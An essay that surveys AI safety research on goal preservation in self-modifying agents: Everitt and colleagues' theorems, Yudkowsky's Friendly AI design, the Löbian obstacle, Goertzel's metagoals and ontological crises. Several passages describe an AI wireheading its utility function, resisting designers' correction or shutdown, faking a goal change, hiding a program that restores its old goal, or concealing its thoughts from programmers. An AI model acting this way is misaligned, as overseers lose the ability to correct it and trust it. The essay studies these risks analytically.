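Realistic value = expected sum over steps n of γⁿ × (utility by the present function), with each future policy choosing its own actions

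Here n counts steps from the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips has made 10 and has enough wire for 90 more. If it keeps its goal, there will be 100 paperclips. If it changes its goal to baking cakes, it will stop at 10 paperclips and bake 1,000 cakes. Leaving out the discount, and letting a cake count as much under the new goal as a paperclip does under the old, the three agents would value the options as follows:

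| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts the cakes because it will want them by the time it bakes them. The ignorant agent counts only paperclips, but it expects to go on making them after the change, so it sees no difference between the options. The realistic agent also counts only paperclips, but it expects to stop making them after the change.

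The hedonistic agent has a better option than cakes, which is a utility function that gives the highest possible score, 1, to everything that could happen. The first theorem shows that always switching to this function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. The total value is then 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could get. For example, if γ is 0.9, the total is 10.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designer expects it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, winning no longer matters to it. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down. The theorem doesn't determine which would happen.

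Miller and colleagues argue instead that if an AI picks a new utility function because it is easy to satisfy, people were wrong about its original goal. The AI wanted a high score, and winning at chess was only a means to that. On this interpretation, the AI has kept its real goal, so the case is no exception to goal preservation, though a designer who wanted a chess player would still be disappointed.

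The theorem about ignorant agents shows that two plans that differ only in one self-modification have the same ignorant value, so an optimal agent of this kind may modify itself at any time or never do so. The danger is that it could damage itself by accident. A robot that doesn't consider how its actions affect its own circuits has no reason to avoid an action that would ruin them, unless the action has some other drawback. Everitt and colleagues expect this mistake in agents whose designers modeled the agent as separate from its environment and unable to change itself.

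Only the third theorem supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose a possible successor would act worse than the present policy after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so it expects less utility from installing that successor than from keeping its present policy. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. The same reasoning applies to each later choice of successor.

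An earlier result by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues note that this is also true of ignorant agents, which are indifferent between modifying themselves and leaving themselves alone. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It still permits useful changes, such as the paperclip agent rewriting its code to run faster, provided the agent will act just as well as before.

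They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers gave the agent a bad goal and want to correct it, an agent that meets these conditions will resist. It will also want to stop learning if they intend its utility function to change as it gradually learns its goal, because it judges each future change by its current function.

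### What the agent has to know about itself

A realistic agent has accurate beliefs by definition, since it correctly predicts what each possible successor would do. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn these facts.

A small change to the paperclip example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the agent can install an upgrade that raises its total output from 100 to 120 paperclips if its goal survives, but cuts it to 10 if the goal doesn't. The agent should install the upgrade if it gives survival a probability above about 0.82. An agent that puts the probability at 0.95 expects 114.5 paperclips and goes ahead. If the true probability is 0.5, the upgrade yields 65 paperclips on average, 35 fewer than the agent would have made without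 it. The agent judged the future by its present goal, as a realistic agent should, but its false belief about the upgrade led it to take a gamble it would have refused had it known the odds.

The instrumental case for truth and the case for goal preservation therefore support each other. An agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to learn what its modifications will do, because without that knowledge it may change its goals by accident. Even small accidental changes could add up over many modifications.

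Knowing the effects of self-modification isn't enough to make an agent keep its goals, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem about hedonistic agents also holds for a version that correctly predicts its future policies. This agent knows that it will stop trying to win at chess and switches anyway, because it judges the future by the goals it will have then. An agent's world model could also describe self-modification correctly while the agent makes its decisions by the ignorant calculation. Such an agent could correctly answer a question about what a rewrite would do to it, then ignore the answer when choosing whether to install the rewrite.

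Accurate beliefs also matter because of another gap in the theorem, which guarantees good behavior only in the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. In other situations, a later policy may act badly. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and is about to take its last action. It sees no way to make more paperclips by killing, so it expects the same result whether or not it still cares about avoiding killing. It could delete that part of its goal, perhaps to save memory, and expect to lose nothing. But if it has overlooked a way to make more paperclips by killing, the deleted part was the only thing that would have stopped it from killing to make them.

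Goal preservation may also give an agent a reason to investigate less. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions now and then, or it may get stuck with a false picture of the world, but it usually expects to lose more than it gains by trying them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only information that can be gathered without loss, and exploration involves some loss. An agent might stop exploring because it wrongly believes it has little left to learn, and it would then be unlikely to discover its mistake.

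### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis has to rely on means-rationality alone, because it is meant to apply to agents with any goals. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the change, it may do everything the goal requires, and afterward it no longer has the goal.

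They claim that an agent that dropped its goals would not be irrational. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AIs will drop their goals.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half painted. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational at any moment.

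The obvious reply is that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall blue then, and she knows it won't become blue unless she keeps wanting that, so pressing the button is as necessary as buying the paint.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack a means it needs to reach its goal. Marian would make this mistake if she threw away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. As long as Marian has the goal, she can't have failed at it by abandoning it, and by the time the wall is left unfinished, she no longer has the goal.

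This answer treats irrationality as failing at a goal one has at the time, but philosophers usually define it differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) calls people instrumentally irrational when they fail to take necessary and effective means to their ends. This doesn't depend on whether they succeed. For example, someone who wants to quit smoking but takes no sensible steps to do so is irrational even if they quit by luck. Marian neglects a necessary means to her goal while she has it, so the exception needs a justification beyond the fact that she will never fail at a goal she still has.

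A better argument on the other side is that the rule connecting means and ends can be read as forbidding only the combination of having an end and not taking the means to it. On this reading, a smoker who wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes can comply either by no longer buying them or by no longer wanting to quit. The rule does not favor keeping the end over abandoning it. But Marian still breaks the rule on the first day, when she has the end and is not taking the means to it.

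The dispute is about what having a goal involves. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, a half-painted wall is a bad outcome by her present standard, whatever she will want tomorrow. If she only wants to avoid failing at whatever goal she has at the time, losing the goal is as good as finishing the wall. An agent that ranks outcomes by a utility function over paperclips is like Marian in the first case, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it. It will keep its goal because changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips, and it needs no further rule of rationality to do so.

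The objection does show that not every possible agent with a goal must protect it. Suppose an agent cares only about the paperclips it makes in its next step. It can make 10 and keep its goal, or make 10 and start wanting cakes. It has no reason to prefer either option. An agent that cares about its next two steps usually does have a reason to keep its goal, since with the new one it might make cakes instead of paperclips in the second step. Goal preservation is therefore a safe prediction only for agents that care about what happens after the change.

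### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Even an agent that cares about the distant future may sometimes serve its present goal best by giving that goal up. In Soares's example, Omega achieves an agent's goal if the agent agrees to replace that goal. Omohundro described a more ordinary case, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the change to an opponent, who is then afraid to attack.

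Miller and colleagues argue that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could sometimes produce more of them by changing that goal. Changing its behavior while keeping the goal would not always be enough, because other agents may respond to the change of goal itself. In their example, a villain who can read his victim's utility function threatens to destroy everything the victim values unless the victim changes it.

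An AI could also change its goal in advance to discourage blackmail. Suppose it expects to have 100 paperclips, and a blackmailer can threaten to destroy 50 of them unless it hands over 20. An AI that cares only about paperclips will hand over the 20, because that leaves it with 80 rather than 50. The blackmailer can work this out, so he makes the threat. Now suppose the AI has publicly changed its utility function so that giving in to blackmail is worse for it than losing 50 paperclips. A blackmailer who believes this has nothing to gain by threatening it, so the AI keeps all 100.

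Some blackmailers might carry out the threat anyway. If the chance of this is q, the AI can expect 100 − 50q paperclips after the change, which is more than 80 when q is below 0.4. The AI therefore needs to estimate accurately how others will react and how it will behave itself.

Resolving not to pay might not work. Once the threat arrived, an AI that still cared only about paperclips would have a reason to break its resolution, and the blackmailer would know it. An AI that had changed its goal would no longer want to pay. Some decision theories might let an agent refuse without changing its goal, because being the kind of agent that refuses prevents threats. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters for blackmail, but they don't pursue it.

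They identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI expects the change to lead to better results by its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the function. The last condition explains why the blackmail case doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's proof assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on its past modifications. That assumption fails if a blackmailer reads the AI's modified code and goes away as a result.

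The change can also be hard to design. An AI that refuses all blackmail needs to distinguish it from ordinary bargaining. Miller and colleagues compare someone who demands at least $80 when splitting $100 to a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. Both withhold something until they get what they ask for, and an AI that refused to deal with anyone who does this would have trouble buying anything.

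A series of such changes can leave the original goal worse off than if the AI had never made any. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to value both equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that cooperation would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The first AI approved each change by the goal it had at the time, yet it ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have protected itself by making the first change conditional on never accepting another that was worse by its original goal, but its ally would have had less reason to trust a new goal with that condition.

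How far an agent preserves its goals therefore depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent around to keep its utility function, since it needn't care how others treat it. They think an AI with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, and one in intense competition with equals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive. These game-theoretic predictions depend on how well such agents could discern one another's goals. In every case, the agent treats keeping its goal as a means, and changes the goal when another means works better.

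An AI would usually prefer to fake a change of goal, because others would then treat it the same way as if it had changed, and it would not have to act on a new goal. It might also make a real change but hide a program that later restores the old goal. Other agents would look for evidence of both tricks, and so would the changed AI, which would not want its old goal back. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AI that has come to care about people as well as paperclips. It remembers no plan to switch back, but its earlier self could have falsified its memories, so it uses considerable computing power to search its own code for a hidden switch.

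## How could a seed AI rewrite itself without replacing its values?

The traffic program has had to decide on only one rewrite so far. A seed AI would go through a long series of rewrites, with each new version choosing the next one. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explains how such a program could keep its values through all of them. He calls an AI Friendly if people would roughly describe its behavior as friendly. His design depends on the AI wanting to stay Friendly, because he thinks nobody can coerce a program that can edit any part of itself.

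### Why a false belief is a poor safeguard

Yudkowsky has a rule against relying on false beliefs because a seed AI keeps learning. Suppose the traffic program's designers want it to leave its goal system alone, so they tell it that editing the goal system would burn out its processor. The program obeys until it understands its processor well enough to see that this is false. It then has no reason left to obey, and it is more capable than when they lied to it.

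Building a falsehood into an AI's code only delays the AI's discovery of it. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer writes special code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. The AI also believes that it believes this, so nothing seems wrong. Once it can form beliefs about its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it.

The rule also covers what programmers tell the AI. A young AI has to take many things on trust, and Yudkowsky calculates how much one statement should change its mind. In his example, the AI starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, and curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000 of them. The programmers say so in 9,000 of those worlds. In the other 90,000, curiosity does not lead to discoveries, and the programmers mistakenly say that it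 does in only 9 of them. After hearing the claim, the AI should believe it with probability 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 percent.

The claim is this persuasive because the programmers rarely make it when it is false. If they made it in a fifth of the worlds where it was false, they would be making it falsely in 18,000 worlds, and hearing it would raise the AI's confidence only to one third. Yudkowsky warns that exaggeration has the same effect. If one in five statements that the programmers label 99 percent certain is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99 percent" as "80 percent."

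### Self-image and self-production

Like a seed AI's goals, its other features last only if the AI's beliefs about itself include them. The AI's goals must also give it a reason to keep each feature. Otherwise, the AI may remove the feature as useless code or damage it while improving something else, even if a human wrote it. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who wants to give the AI a craving for ice cream. Putting the craving in the source code would achieve no more than typing it as a suggestion, which the AI could reject.

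The most durable features are those the AI would have invented on its own. If someone replaces its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deletes its memory of the original, the AI will eventually write a fast one again. Yudkowsky calls this *self-production*. Programmers can add a feature before the AI is intelligent enough to think of it, provided the AI would think of it later. A feature justified by a false belief fails this test, because a better-informed AI would not reinvent it.

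Sorting is an easy case because speed is useful for almost any goal, but terminal goals are harder. If an error erased the traffic program's goal of fewer accidents, along with everything connected to it, no fact about roads would lead the program to reinvent it. Yudkowsky accepts that some circularity may be unavoidable, since the goal system has to judge its own parts. He relies on a core that aims to be Friendly and treats its programmers' code as evidence of what they think its goals should be, so that the AI can correct mistakes in the rest of the goal system.

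The AI also needs a reason to protect the code that stores its goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes a goal from its representation in memory. It would be circular to justify caring about hamburgers by saying that you would otherwise have fewer hamburgers. But a person can refuse a lobotomy because she values her intelligence, even though her frontal lobes help her make that decision. Similarly, the traffic program can protect the memory that holds its goal because damage to that memory would lead to accidents.

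Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can't yet predict the effects of changing its goal system should not change it, but can make exceptions as its predictions improve. He prefers this to permanently sealing off the goal system, which he expects to work only while the AI is young.

### Unity of will

Since the AI could undo any safeguard it disagreed with, Yudkowsky looks for safeguards the AI would choose for itself. He expects the AI and its programmers to agree on these if both judge the AI as they would a third party, and he calls this agreement *unity of will*. The traffic program would probably recommend precautions for a similar program that was new and untested. Its own code is just as new and untested, so it should recommend the same precautions for itself. Yudkowsky thinks this impartiality would come naturally to an AI, though it is hard for humans. He was writing about programs that people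 design by hand, but an AI trained on human writing might pick up the human habit of arguing in its own favor.

One safeguard is a rule that the AI must never hide its thoughts from its programmers. A later version might decide that hiding them was justified, and it could even be right, for example if a programmer were about to damage its goals by mistake. The present version should ask how likely a later version is to have lost its goals, given only that it wants to hide something. Suppose that one later version in 1,000 will have lost its goals and want to conceal this, while one in 10,000 will have a good reason for concealment. Then ten out of eleven versions that want to hide something will have lost their goals. The present version should therefore support a safeguard that prevents all concealment, even when it would be justified.

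To enforce the rule, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI and its programmers build a subsystem that writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. An intention to hide something would then appear in the record before the AI could act on it. He admits that this works only if the intention is visible in the summary and people can recognize it. The AI cooperates because it correctly believes that a young AI is more likely than its programmers to be wrong about what is Friendly.

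Yudkowsky also wants the AI to find out how it would behave if its beliefs or reasoning were faulty. In what he calls a *wisdom tournament*, the AI solves a problem and then solves it again under a handicap. It might suppress some of its memories, or simulate a version of itself with unreliable hardware, false information and bad moral advice. If the simulated version would lose its goals, the AI looks for a general habit of thought that would have preserved them and that it could have adopted without already knowing the answer.

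These tests use falsehoods, but the AI running them knows they are false. A simulated hostile version might escape or influence the real one, and Yudkowsky is not sure how to prevent this. His best idea is a "shadowself" that can't see the real AI's thoughts but whose own thoughts are all visible to the real AI. He would add two layers of protection, and if the weaker one ever failed, he would give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

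### What the program must know before a rewrite

Before the traffic program installs new code, it needs accurate information about its goal, what the new code will do, and how reliable its test of that code is. If it misdescribes its goal as a low number in the accident log, it may correctly predict that the new code will lower that number and install it, even though the code works by editing the log. A more careful test would not reveal this mistake, because the program would still be comparing the code with the wrong goal.

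The program can try to predict what the new code will do by reading it, running it on simulated traffic, or trying to prove something about it. Simulation shows only how the code behaves in situations the program anticipates. A rewrite might act exactly like the old version on a million ordinary days and then ignore cyclists during a power failure.

The program also has to estimate how often its test is wrong. Suppose that 9,000 out of 10,000 possible rewrites keep the goal, and that the test passes 95 percent of these but also 5 percent of the others. It will pass 8,550 good rewrites and 50 bad ones, so a rewrite that passes has kept the goal with probability 0.994. If the rewrite also passes a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the probability rises to 0.9997. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 0.994.

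A rewrite can also change the test. A new version with the right goal but a less accurate test will approve changes that the old version would have rejected. The program therefore has to preserve both its goal and its ability to recognize a bad rewrite.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewrites

If each rewrite independently keeps the goals with probability p, then n rewrites all keep them with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the chance that 100 rewrites all keep the goals is about 0.37. To raise that chance to 0.95, p must be about 0.9995, or about one failure in 2,000 rewrites. The single test just described would give a chance of 0.56 over 100 rewrites, and the two independent tests would give 0.97.

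Failures may not be independent. Suppose they all come from one flaw in the test, which has a 0.01 probability of being present and would ruin every rewrite. The chance that all 100 rewrites keep the goals is still 0.99. But the program learns little from seeing 99 rewrites pass the test, because they would also pass if the test were flawed.

A program can also limit the total risk directly. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change passes a statistical test with a fixed error budget. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent, so a program with a total budget of 0.05 could allow a risk of 0.025 for the first rewrite and halve it for each one after that. By the twentieth rewrite, the permitted risk would be about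 one in 21 million. The 2026 system avoids the hardest part of the problem by leaving its underlying model frozen, so its tests can only select among behaviors that the model already produces.

### Rewriting only on proof

One way to reach very high reliability is to require a proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. If "beneficial" means better by the machine's present goals, a rewrite that abandons those goals will usually fail this test. But a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the traffic program assumes that drivers always stop at red lights, it can correctly prove that a rewrite is safe and still cause accidents. Requiring a proof also makes the program reject many good rewrites whose benefits it can't prove.

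Another difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in their work on *tiling agents*. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes these agents as creating similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. If all the versions reason from the same axioms, the original can trust its successors only if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

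Call the axioms and rules of proof T. The present program takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the program has to show that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't list the successor's future actions, since the successor is supposed to think of new ones. It knows only that the successor will have found a proof in T that each action is safe. It therefore needs the following principle for every claim P that the successor might prove:

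If P has a proof in T, then P is true.

T can prove this seemingly harmless principle for a particular P only if it can prove P itself, even though the program already relies on T. This result is Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, and it applies to any system with ordinary arithmetic and computable rules of proof.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the principle for some P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that P has no proof in T, since P would otherwise be true. If P has no proof in T, assuming that P is false can't lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false thus contradicts T, so T proves P.

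The program can thus approve a successor's action if it can prove for itself that the action is safe, but it can't approve in advance every action the successor will later prove safe. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The program may be right to trust its own reasoning even though it can't prove that it is, and the obstacle doesn't show that T is unreliable or that the successor will do anything wrong.

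The program could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A program that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. Each rewrite uses up one level, so after 100 rewrites the program is left with T and can't approve another successor of the same kind.

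### Later work on the obstacle

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and his coauthors sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. They study several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence.

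*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes, weakens that work's assumption about how well the agent knows what its future self will find best. In the notes' calculation, an error in this knowledge adds to the final error without being multiplied. For example, if the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by 0.02, this adds at most 0.02 to the error in its decision about whether to modify itself. The notes do not guarantee that the agent will keep its properties. That would require the error to shrink toward zero for all possible modifications as the agent learned.

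A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed. The rest of the AI could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to argue that the AI would have the desired properties. The AI could not improve the fixed level, so this would be a safer substitute for an unrestricted seed AI rather than a proof that an unrestricted one is safe.

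### Which imperfections grow with each rewrite

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that judges the future by its present goals will keep them, assuming it always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. They consider agents that choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly inaccurate model of their environment, or discount the future too heavily. For each imperfection, they calculate how much of the achievable value the agent could lose after many modifications.

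Only imperfect choice causes a loss that can grow over time. If the agent's choices at the start fall short of the best possible expected value by at most ε, the worst expected loss looking forward from step t is

Loss from imperfect choice = the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

Here γ is again the discount factor, and each step has a utility between 0 and 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could ever lose. For an inaccurate world model, the bound does not depend on t:

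Loss from an inaccurate world model = 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

In this formula, ε is the largest error in the probability that the agent gives to any set of possible next observations. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01 in both formulas, the bounds are as follows, out of a possible total of 10:

| Step | Imperfect choice | Inaccurate world model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
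| 45 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 1.65 |

The important difference between the two columns is that only one grows. Their starting values can't be compared, because ε measures something different in each. The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, a loss that will occur at step 45 counts for only about a hundredth of its size, so the agent can install a successor that will lose 1 at step 45 while its present choice is only 0.01 worse than the best. With heavier discounting, the damage comes sooner. The bound reaches the maximum by step 9 when γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 when γ is 0.99.

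An agent that always chooses the best action according to a slightly wrong world model may choose poorly, but it will not install a successor that it expects to choose worse than it does. The same is true of an agent with a slightly wrong utility function or discount factor. In all three cases, the agent's errors persist through self-modification but don't grow.

This seems to suggest that accurate beliefs about the environment matter less for goal preservation than good decision-making. Tětek and colleagues assume that these beliefs do not depend on the agent's modifications, and that the agent selects its next policy directly. Their result for inaccurate world models therefore doesn't cover an agent that is wrong about what its own new code will do. If the traffic program misreads the code and installs a bad successor, it has chosen a worse action than the best available, and the effects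 of this kind of imperfection can grow. A seed AI may therefore tolerate a small, stable error about traffic more easily than one about itself.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it. They suggest studying whether an agent that knew about its imperfections would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors.

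### Goals that change slowly

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that an advanced AI will keep a fixed set of goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that human values are ambiguous and still changing, so an exact copy of them may not be consistent. He also expects an AI to get around any code its designers try to make unchangeable, perhaps by persuading or bribing someone to change it. He proposes giving the AI a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change.

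One version aims at stability. It requires each change in the goals to be smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor:

distance from new goals to present goals < c × distance from present goals to previous goals, with c below 1

If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.5, later changes are smaller than 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The goals can then never move more than 2 from where they started, however often the AI rewrites itself. Goertzel expects that events will keep disturbing a real AI's goals, so the changes won't shrink exactly this way but will settle at a small average size.

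The other version, *moderated goal evolution*, allows the goals to keep changing but limits how fast they change. An AI might prefer it if its present goals had proved impossible to achieve for a long time. But this does not limit how far the goals can eventually move. If they move by the maximum of 0.1 in the same direction at every rewrite, they will have moved by 10 after 100 rewrites. The traffic program could come to care slightly more about speed with each rewrite, until it cared about nothing else. Programmers would have time to notice and object, but that would help only if they could still correct the program.

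Goertzel calls his mathematics semi-formal and lists several ways the argument could fail. The AI might put too little effort into the metagoal, or a rare event might change its goals drastically. The measure of distance might miss an important difference between two goals. Replacing "prevent accidents" with "prevent recorded accidents" is a small change to the text but could greatly change what the program does. He also considers letting the AI revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, which would give it more freedom but require more assumptions to keep the changes under control.

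Goertzel's proposal gives the AI a reason to understand itself. To keep its goals within the limit, it must predict how each modification will affect them, which it couldn't do if its code became too complicated for it to analyze. Goertzel therefore expects the AI to prefer changes that let it keep understanding itself. He thinks this preference would be strongest in an AI that moderated its goal evolution by searching widely among possible modifications, and weaker in one that only made each change smaller than the last.

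*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) extends the idea to accidental damage. Goertzel calls a goal *stored* if the system contains a sentence expressing it, *stable* if the system's deliberate changes do not lead away from it, and *possessed* if the system would rebuild it after losing that sentence. The traffic program might possess its goal if it could rebuild that goal from its records of past accidents, its reasons for past decisions and its rules for controlling the lights.

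Such a system stays close to its goal if repair keeps up with the damage from rewriting. Suppose that each rewrite moves the system 1 unit away from its goal. If repair then removes half of the total distance, the system is never more than 2 units away. If repair removes only 0.5 units each time, the distance grows by 0.5 per rewrite without limit. No single step looks worse than the others, so the system has to measure its total distance from the goal before it accepts the next change. Goertzel proposes deleting goals from sandboxed copies of his own AI systems and timing their recovery, but he had not yet run these experiments when he wrote the essay.

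### How a person differs from a seed AI

A person who tries to change her own motives faces some of the same problems. Suppose a lawyer wants to care less about winning cases so that she spends more time with her children. She judges the change by what she wants now. She needs to know why winning matters to her. If she wants to win to earn her father's respect, she may give up the cases and start competing at something else. She also has to predict what the change will do to her and judge how reliable her prediction is.

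False beliefs are fragile safeguards for people too. A man who stays sober only because he believes that one drink would kill him loses his reason to stay sober if he has a drink and survives. Someone who avoids drinking because he knows what it has done to his family can learn more about alcohol without losing that reason.

The analogy is weaker for checking a change in advance. People can't read the code that produces their motives or copy themselves to try out a new motive for a year. At 18, Goertzel thought he would never have children because they would distract him from research, and he couldn't test this by running a copy of himself that became a father. He now has five children and still has a research career. A seed AI could run such a test, examine the copy's code as well as its behavior, and delete the copy if something went wrong. It could also erase its memory of solving a problem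 to see whether it would solve the problem again, as in Yudkowsky's wisdom tournaments.

People also have no separate component that holds their goals. Yudkowsky points out that a person's terminal goals could be identified with their stated principles, their emotions, or their pleasure and pain, depending on how one looks at the mind. Goertzel describes a person's honesty as spread across their habits, memories, relationships and ability to notice deception. This makes a person's values harder to change deliberately, but it also protects them from the kind of single mistake that could make the traffic program lose its goal, such as one wrong line in its goal system.

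Human methods of self-control may be poor models for an AI. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who swears never to break a promise under any circumstances. This oath can be worthwhile even if there is a 1 percent chance of a situation in which breaking the promise would be right, because allowing for that exception might halve the person's resolve. An AI whose resolve does not weaken in this way could allow the exception and be just as reliable in every other case.

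An AI built from a neural network that it could not interpret would lack some of the advantages of a seed AI. It could copy itself, run the copies and watch what they did, but it could not read its own motives. Like a person, it would have to infer its goals from behavior.

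## What happens to a goal when its owner's picture of the world proves wrong?

An agent can lose its goal by learning something true, as well as through a bad rewrite. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by trying to make people more compassionate and to raise church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls.

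A world model's *ontology* is the set of things that exist according to the model, such as souls, coins or particles. An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it discovers that its goal uses terms that don't exactly match anything in a better world model. Tegmark, a physicist, points out that an AI's reason to improve its world model can conflict with its reason to keep its goal. An agent that seeks truth only as a means to its goal may learn something that leaves it without a goal.

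Good's theorem assumes that every act has a utility under every hypothesis, so it doesn't cover this case. The soul-saving AI's utility function ranks worlds by how many souls reach heaven, and it may have no entry for a world without souls. Its designers could enter zero for all such worlds, but the AI would then decide entirely by what would be best if souls do exist. Suppose the AI now gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and a church campaign would save 1,000 of them if they do. The campaign has an expected value of 0.001, which is higher than that of any option that would save no souls even if they exist, so the AI would carry on as before.

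Tegmark also expects problems when an AI comes to understand its own design. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them desires, such as for sex, that usually led to children. People who understand this still use contraceptives. An AI might likewise find its programmed goal banal and look for loopholes. But people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They kept their actual desires and satisfied them without having children. The example is better evidence that an agent may never adopt its designer's purpose than that it will abandon a goal once it understands where the goal came from.

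### De Blanc's translation between world models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a systematic way to carry a goal over from an old world model to a new one. One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer calculate how well it is meeting its goal.

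An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

He works instead with *finite state models*, in which the world is in one of a finite number of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, with probabilities that depend on the new state. The agent starts with a model whose states have utilities, and later comes to believe a model with different states.

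De Blanc connects the two with a map, φ, which gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The old utilities then determine the new ones:

Utility of new state s = sum over old states r of φ(r given s) × utility of r

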